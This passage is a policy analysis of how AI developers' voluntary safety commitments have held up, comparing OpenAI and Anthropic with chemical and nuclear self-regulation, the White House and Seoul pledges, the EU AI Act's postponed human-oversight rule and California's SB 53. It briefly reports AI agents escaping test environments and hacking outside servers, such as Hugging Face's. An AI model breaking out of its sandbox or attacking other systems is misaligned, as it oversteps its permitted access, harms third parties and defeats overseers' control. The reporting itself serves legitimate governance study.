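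In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units in 2023 and had 1,000 by 2027, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

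OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by the technology news site TNW. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received the pledged 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI set no yearly schedule and named nobody to check delivery, so it could let the pledge lapse without formally withdrawing it.

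OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

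The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI meets it. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks because a rival's carelessness can make it easier for OpenAI to meet. Once one company has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger.

OpenAI also stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the main risks it tracks. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. By then, first Anthropic and then OpenAI had reserved the right to lower their safeguards because of a competitor.

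### Learning, and the direction of the changes

Both companies defend revising their safety frameworks as a way to apply what they have learned. Anthropic points out that language models were essentially chat programs in 2023, but by 2026 could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. A policy that nobody could change would not have covered most of the new risks.

Some revisions came from experience. In 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses in its framework's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It found that testing every three months had led to rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months. Longer intervals might well produce better tests, but they also leave more time for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed.

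If Anthropic revised its framework mainly because it learned more about the dangers, some changes should have loosened its duties and others tightened them. The table lists the main changes to what the company must test for, protect against or hold back, except those that did not clearly loosen or tighten its duties.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not three | Looser |
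| October 2024 | Ability to copy itself and survive alone leads to more testing, not automatic safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
| October 2024 | Safeguards may fall if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
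| May 2025 | Third-level security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause removed | Looser |
| July 2026 | Research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Looser |

Seven of the nine changes loosened the policy. If each change had been equally likely to loosen or tighten it, seven or more would have loosened it about 9% of the time. This is only suggestive evidence, because the changes were not independent and another reader might classify them differently. Anthropic's explanation of the largest change is more informative. The company said it had learned that pausing unilaterally might be too costly, a lesson about the market rather than about how dangerous the models are.

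The company's disclosure duties mostly became stricter. Since February it has had to publish a risk report every three to six months, and since July it has had to reveal when it redacts one. But it now shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, when it used to share them with nearly all its staff.

Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, although the safeguards were in force on paper. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious item in the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the reports, changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

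Anthropic has kept some of its non-binding goals too. It promised to build a system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. This promise was much easier to keep than a pause, because building a better testing system does not require a company to fall behind competitors. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

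### The people who held OpenAI to its promises

In November 2023 four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors left the board.

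During the crisis, the directors reportedly asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This proposal was probably the closest OpenAI has come to its charter's idea of joining a safety-minded rival. The board's authority was legally binding, but it was useless in practice once the staff and the main investor could take the business elsewhere.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he had already been worried about the company's culture and that the removal of three safety-focused directors was decisive for him. He estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by that August. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about those risks. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested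 shares if they criticized the company. It dropped that practice after Vox reported it.

OpenAI also kept reorganizing its safety teams. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Its Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until early 2026, when the company moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

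Safety researchers who are spread across teams may notice problems earlier because they work beside the people building a model. But they then report to managers whose main job is to release it, and the company has fewer safety groups whose leaders can object together.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early accounts said that OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing it with an outside safety organization (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

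ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, highlighted their fear that the firings would discourage others from speaking up.

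Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule to do safety work. There was a precedent in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety planning document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

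Whatever the truth about either case, a safety researcher at OpenAI now has reason to ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

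Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees who report violations and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Its board can amend the policy, including these promises.

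### Trustees, attorneys general and resident evaluators

Both companies have accepted arrangements that should make promises harder to drop. They give very different people a say.

| Arrangement | Who can end it | What outsiders may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stockholders, by a large supermajority, under the terms described in 2023 | Nothing directly, but the trust can order an outside review, which may be public |
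| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California | OpenAI cannot end them alone; an attorney general could agree to changes or stop enforcing them | No new right to publish |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic or METR | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI or the assessors | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

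Anthropic created its trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose directors, eventually a majority of the board. Trustees could in principle replace directors who abandoned the company's mission. But they did not have to approve the 2026 rewrite of the policy, because the board only has to consult them on changes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust must also approve any risk report that justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. That veto covers the argument Anthropic is most likely to use under competitive pressure, but the board could remove it by revising the policy again.

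OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general come closest to a binding rule. In October 2025, to keep them from opposing its conversion into a more conventional company, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also agreed that those directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security matters. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

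An attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these terms. But the states' bargaining power was greatest before the conversion, and elected officials with many other demands on their attention now have to keep watching the company. The terms also leave OpenAI free to rewrite its safety framework. They protect the committee's power to stop a release but set no conditions under which it must do so, and OpenAI's history shows that a board can struggle to use a power it clearly has.

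Resident evaluators are the newest arrangement. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers OpenAI had dismissed had urged it in their letter to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

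METR's reviews show what this access can achieve. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its February risk report after an earlier review, and the November review contradicted Anthropic on a central question days before the company's shares went on sale. Anthropic still made METR leave out most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

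Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners omits the main difference, which is that examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and the bank cannot make them leave. Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require embedded evaluators by law and notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. Even a legal right of entry would not guarantee frank answers from staff. OpenAI's evaluators began work weeks after Korbak said he had lost his job over how he talked to one of them.

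## Measured compliance with voluntary commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI are only two companies, and their safety frameworks are a few years old. Two other hazardous industries have relied on voluntary commitments for much longer. In 1979, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants, and chemical manufacturers have had a shared code since 1989. Researchers have had time to compare the chemical companies' promises with what their plants released.

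### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of them with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

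Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which specified what companies should set up but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

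Supporters expected this to work anyway, because executives who met regularly would embarrass the laggards and share good methods. Skeptics expected the worst polluters to join for the publicity and then do little. King and Lenox could test both predictions because federal law has required manufacturers to report each plant's toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belong to the association.

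King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and part of the industry. A plant with 200 workers that released 1,300 weighted pounds would score badly if similar plants typically released 1,000, even if plants in a dirtier part of the industry released far more.

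Members polluted more than similar companies outside the program, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster.

The finding that members improved more slowly is not secure, because it stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

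Companies also chose whether to join, which could distort the comparison. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the program would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting a company's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join. A Dow plant in Louisiana would then come under the code for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so a change in its emissions is more likely to be an effect of the code. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another.

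The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to between three and four years of average reductions. The figure depends heavily on the method. In the draft, most versions of the analysis found no effect on pollution relative to plant size, and a few found an increase of 7% to 9%. Neither paper found that members cut pollution more than other companies on average.

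The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. When they used a method that matched similar plants, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favor the program.

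One plausible explanation is that managers already want to prevent explosions, which destroy the company's equipment, injure its staff and make the news, so they will use good advice. They have less reason to cut steady emissions, which mostly harm people outside the plant. If this is right, a voluntary code helps companies do what they already have reason to do. Such a code would be more useful for preventing AI failures that embarrass the developer than for preventing those that harm only other people.

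### Certification by outside auditors

The association eventually changed the program. In 2002, one of its defenders told Duke University's student newspaper that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

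Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to explain that way, since plants report emissions every year.

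Auditors were probably checking the wrong thing, because a company can have an excellent management system on paper, with targets it set itself, and still pollute as much as before. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checking and pressure from governments or campaign groups among the features of effective programs. Responsible Care's certification added outside auditors but no emissions limits.

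### How nuclear operators inspect one another

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit company, in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since then.

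INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* describes full peer reviews by teams of about 18 to 25 people, some borrowed from other operators. The inspectors also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive.

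Chief executives must then attend a meeting to discuss the plant evaluations with one another, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

A bad evaluation can also cost a company money, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the operators own, and the results affect each member's premiums. If a company does not respond to criticism, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership.

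Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. The NRC does its own inspections, and by 1991 it also required its resident inspectors to read INPO's reports on their plants, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but the problems continued. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's peer pressure worked much better after that. It told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

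In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. King and Lenox summarize his reasons for thinking that INPO had advantages over Responsible Care: there were few operators, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company for ignoring its peers.

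| | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The member itself | INPO staff and people from other operators |
| What they check | Progress in adopting listed practices | How well the plant actually runs |
| Who sees the result | The trade association | INPO's members, the insurer and the NRC's resident inspector |
| What a bad result costs | Little beyond embarrassment and an offer of help | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs and possible suspension |
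| What the regulator can do | Enforce pollution law, but not the code | Shut the plant for breaking federal rules |
| Competition among members | Often intense | Limited for much of INPO's history |

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every operator joined, so there are no similar nonmembers to compare them with, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for such industry programs. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly and that the median plant now achieves more than 93% of its possible output, but nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. Its inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, corrosion that both INPO and the NRC had missed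 for years.

INPO also keeps its reports from the public. It argues that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said, and that companies would start defending themselves instead of improving. The argument is reasonable, but secrecy may have left people who lived near the plants unaware of problems that operators knew about. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about a dozen public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

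### The White House commitments

A team at Arizona State University found 634 voluntary AI programs that organizations had published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019, Tech Monitor reported. Only about three in ten had any publicly mentioned mechanism for enforcement or implementation. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant hoped that the database of these programs would suggest ways to make such programs more effective and credible.

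The best-known US program came later, in July 2023, when seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish reports on the models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew these commitments, so they have outlasted the administration that negotiated them.

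Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

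The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Compliance was weakest on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower one.) Only two companies could show that they shared safety information with the government, both through signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

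Some of the high scores mean very little. The average for labeling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they did not make models that produced either. Four of the 30 questions were about this commitment, so those companies started with 13 points out of 100, the same as Apple's total score.

Vague wording also made compliance hard to score. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that conflicted with the commitment. A stricter scorer could have justified a much lower average from the same documents.

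### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check than most because it calls for a published document by a set date.

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks, according to METR's count. This slightly overstates compliance because it includes Elon Musk's company xAI, which had published only a draft that applied to future models and not to those it was already selling. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six.

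Publishing a framework was also the easiest commitment to meet. The signatories had agreed to define risks they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. If compliance only meant having a framework, Anthropic would also count as compliant both before and after February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, even though that promise was much closer to what the companies had agreed in Seoul.

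Google had published its framework on time, but faced a dispute over one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a safety report until mid-April. Critics found the six-page report thin, and Google published a fuller version later that month. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

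Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. It had labeled the March release "experimental" and said that it publishes a full report once a model becomes generally available. The Seoul text partly supports Google, because it calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reports on individual models. Google's 2023 promise to the White House supports the company less, because it covered reports on all significant new public releases, though it also set no deadline.

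Google probably complied with the wording of both documents, but the critics are right about their purpose. People need a safety report when they start using a model, and calling this one "experimental" didn't change what it could do. If a company can postpone its report by choosing a label, it controls when its duty begins. A better commitment would require the report on the day anyone outside the company first gets access.

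Broader scorecards gave AI companies low marks in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile, gave companies an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The compilers had changed some questions, so not all of the drop reflects greater secrecy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest mark, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

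Later scores are harder to interpret as measures of voluntary compliance. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so a company that publishes one now may only be obeying the law.

### What the scores can measure

These AI scorecards all depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and the companies had not promised to disclose most of that information. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its commitment. Security is the clearest example, since a company with good defenses has some reason not to describe them.

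The 53% average that Wang and colleagues found could arise even if all 16 companies had behaved equally well. If each company had kept 80% of its promises, but half published evidence of everything they did and the other half published evidence of only a third of it, the first group would score 80% and the second about 27%, for an average of 53%.

Scores based on public documents can also overstate compliance. A scorer would have given Anthropic full credit for its filters meant to block help with biological weapons, until the company disclosed that the filters had not been running on its contractors' conversations. METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its research speed only because METR had internal data that no scorer has.

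METR's role inside Anthropic is the nearest thing AI has to an INPO inspection, but it shares most of that system's weaknesses and lacks some of its strengths. Some of the evidence stays secret, as it does in the nuclear industry. Rival chief executives do not meet to review the results, no shared insurer raises a company's premiums in response, and no US agency both licenses frontier models and can switch them off. AI companies also compete far harder than the utilities did when they founded INPO.

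Companies also chose whether to sign, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Having two more months probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case signing may have changed very little. The study has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that refused to sign, so it cannot separate the effect of signing from existing differences between companies. Neither the White House nor the Seoul list includes DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers.

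King and Lenox could make that comparison for chemicals because a binding rule unrelated to Responsible Care required every sizable plant, member or not, to report the same types of emissions to the same agency. Those reports provided the most reliable evidence about a voluntary program. An equivalent for AI might require every large developer to report security breaches, safeguard failures and the hours a model ran without its required monitoring, whatever the developer had promised. Researchers could then check whether companies that signed pledges had fewer failures than those that did not.

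## AI statutes under pressure in Europe and the United States

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents, and no single leader can withdraw either law. Even so, the EU amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026, postponing its main rule on human oversight by at least 16 months. The rule had been due to start six days later.

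### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. This means either standalone software for uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, or AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

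- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot faults
- stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14's general rule does not require a person to approve each output, so it is closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to a requirement for a human in the loop. The article is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, such as facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

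Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must build in the controls for human oversight or specify them. Deployers, which use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Suppose an employer's software ranks 600 job applications a day and one trained recruiter has eight hours to oversee it, or 48 seconds per application. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to judge whether the oversight was effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has a button for overruling the software, while an experiment could plant 50 bad rankings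 and count how many the recruiter corrects.

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A European army could therefore use targeting software like Maven without meeting Article 14, but the Act would apply if a police force later used the same software.

### How the EU postponed it

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause or grace period. But on November 19 the Commission proposed a delay, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

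The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. It wanted the high-risk duties to begin a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, dropped that condition and chose fixed dates. Standalone systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and AI inside regulated products has until August 2, 2028.

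Parliament approved the package on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The Council gave final approval on June 29. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act after it was proposed, but postponed the Act's main duties in just over eight months.

Lawmakers did not repeal Article 14. It has been law since August 2024, but nobody will have to follow it until December 2027 at the earliest, so those 40 months provide no evidence of how long compliance with it would last.

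The delay could also have effects after 2027. The original Act mostly exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers significantly changed the design. The Commission proposed moving that cut-off to the new start date. Under that rule, a company could start selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14.

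### The case for waiting

A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal duty. Without the standard, it has to guess what a regulator will accept. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because they lacked standards and technical guidelines. The Commission had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

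Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards are meant to turn the law's requirements into concrete processes. If the duties had started on time, regulators in 27 countries could have interpreted "effectively overseen" in different ways, and a small company might have paid for one design only to find that the standard later required another. Openly postponing a duty is also more honest than leaving it in force while regulators quietly ignore breaches.

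This is a good argument for delaying the design duties but a weaker one for delaying the duties of deployers. Lawmakers could have started the deployers' duties on time, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to put a trained person in charge and let that person overrule the software.

Setting fixed dates was the right choice. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, so tying the start date to the drafting would have given some of them a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive only if companies believe the dates will hold. If the standards are still unfinished in the autumn of 2027, the companies can again argue for a delay.

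### The powers that started on time

The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. ComplexDiscovery noted in the summer that the Commission's AI Office was still due to take on its enforcement role on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus expanded that role and added new bans, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Since that date the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The argument about missing standards was much weaker for these rules, which cover far fewer companies. Since July 2025 those companies have also had a code of practice on how to comply.

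The first test came almost at once, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

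*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If they are wrong, the EU will have no binding rules for an experimental model that attacks another company during testing.

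### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He signed a less strict bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first US law regulating developers of frontier models.

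SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers topics such as risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

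California's SB 53 makes a company's promises binding, but the company still chooses what to promise. A developer whose framework requires an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test. But it has probably complied if it deletes the requirement before releasing the model, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to accept that justification.

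A company can also keep its more ambitious promises outside its legal compliance framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later it removed its promise to pause from the scaling policy, which it described as voluntary, so SB 53 may never have covered that promise.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is limited to employees who work on critical safety risks and reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it probably would not protect a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed for talking to METR.

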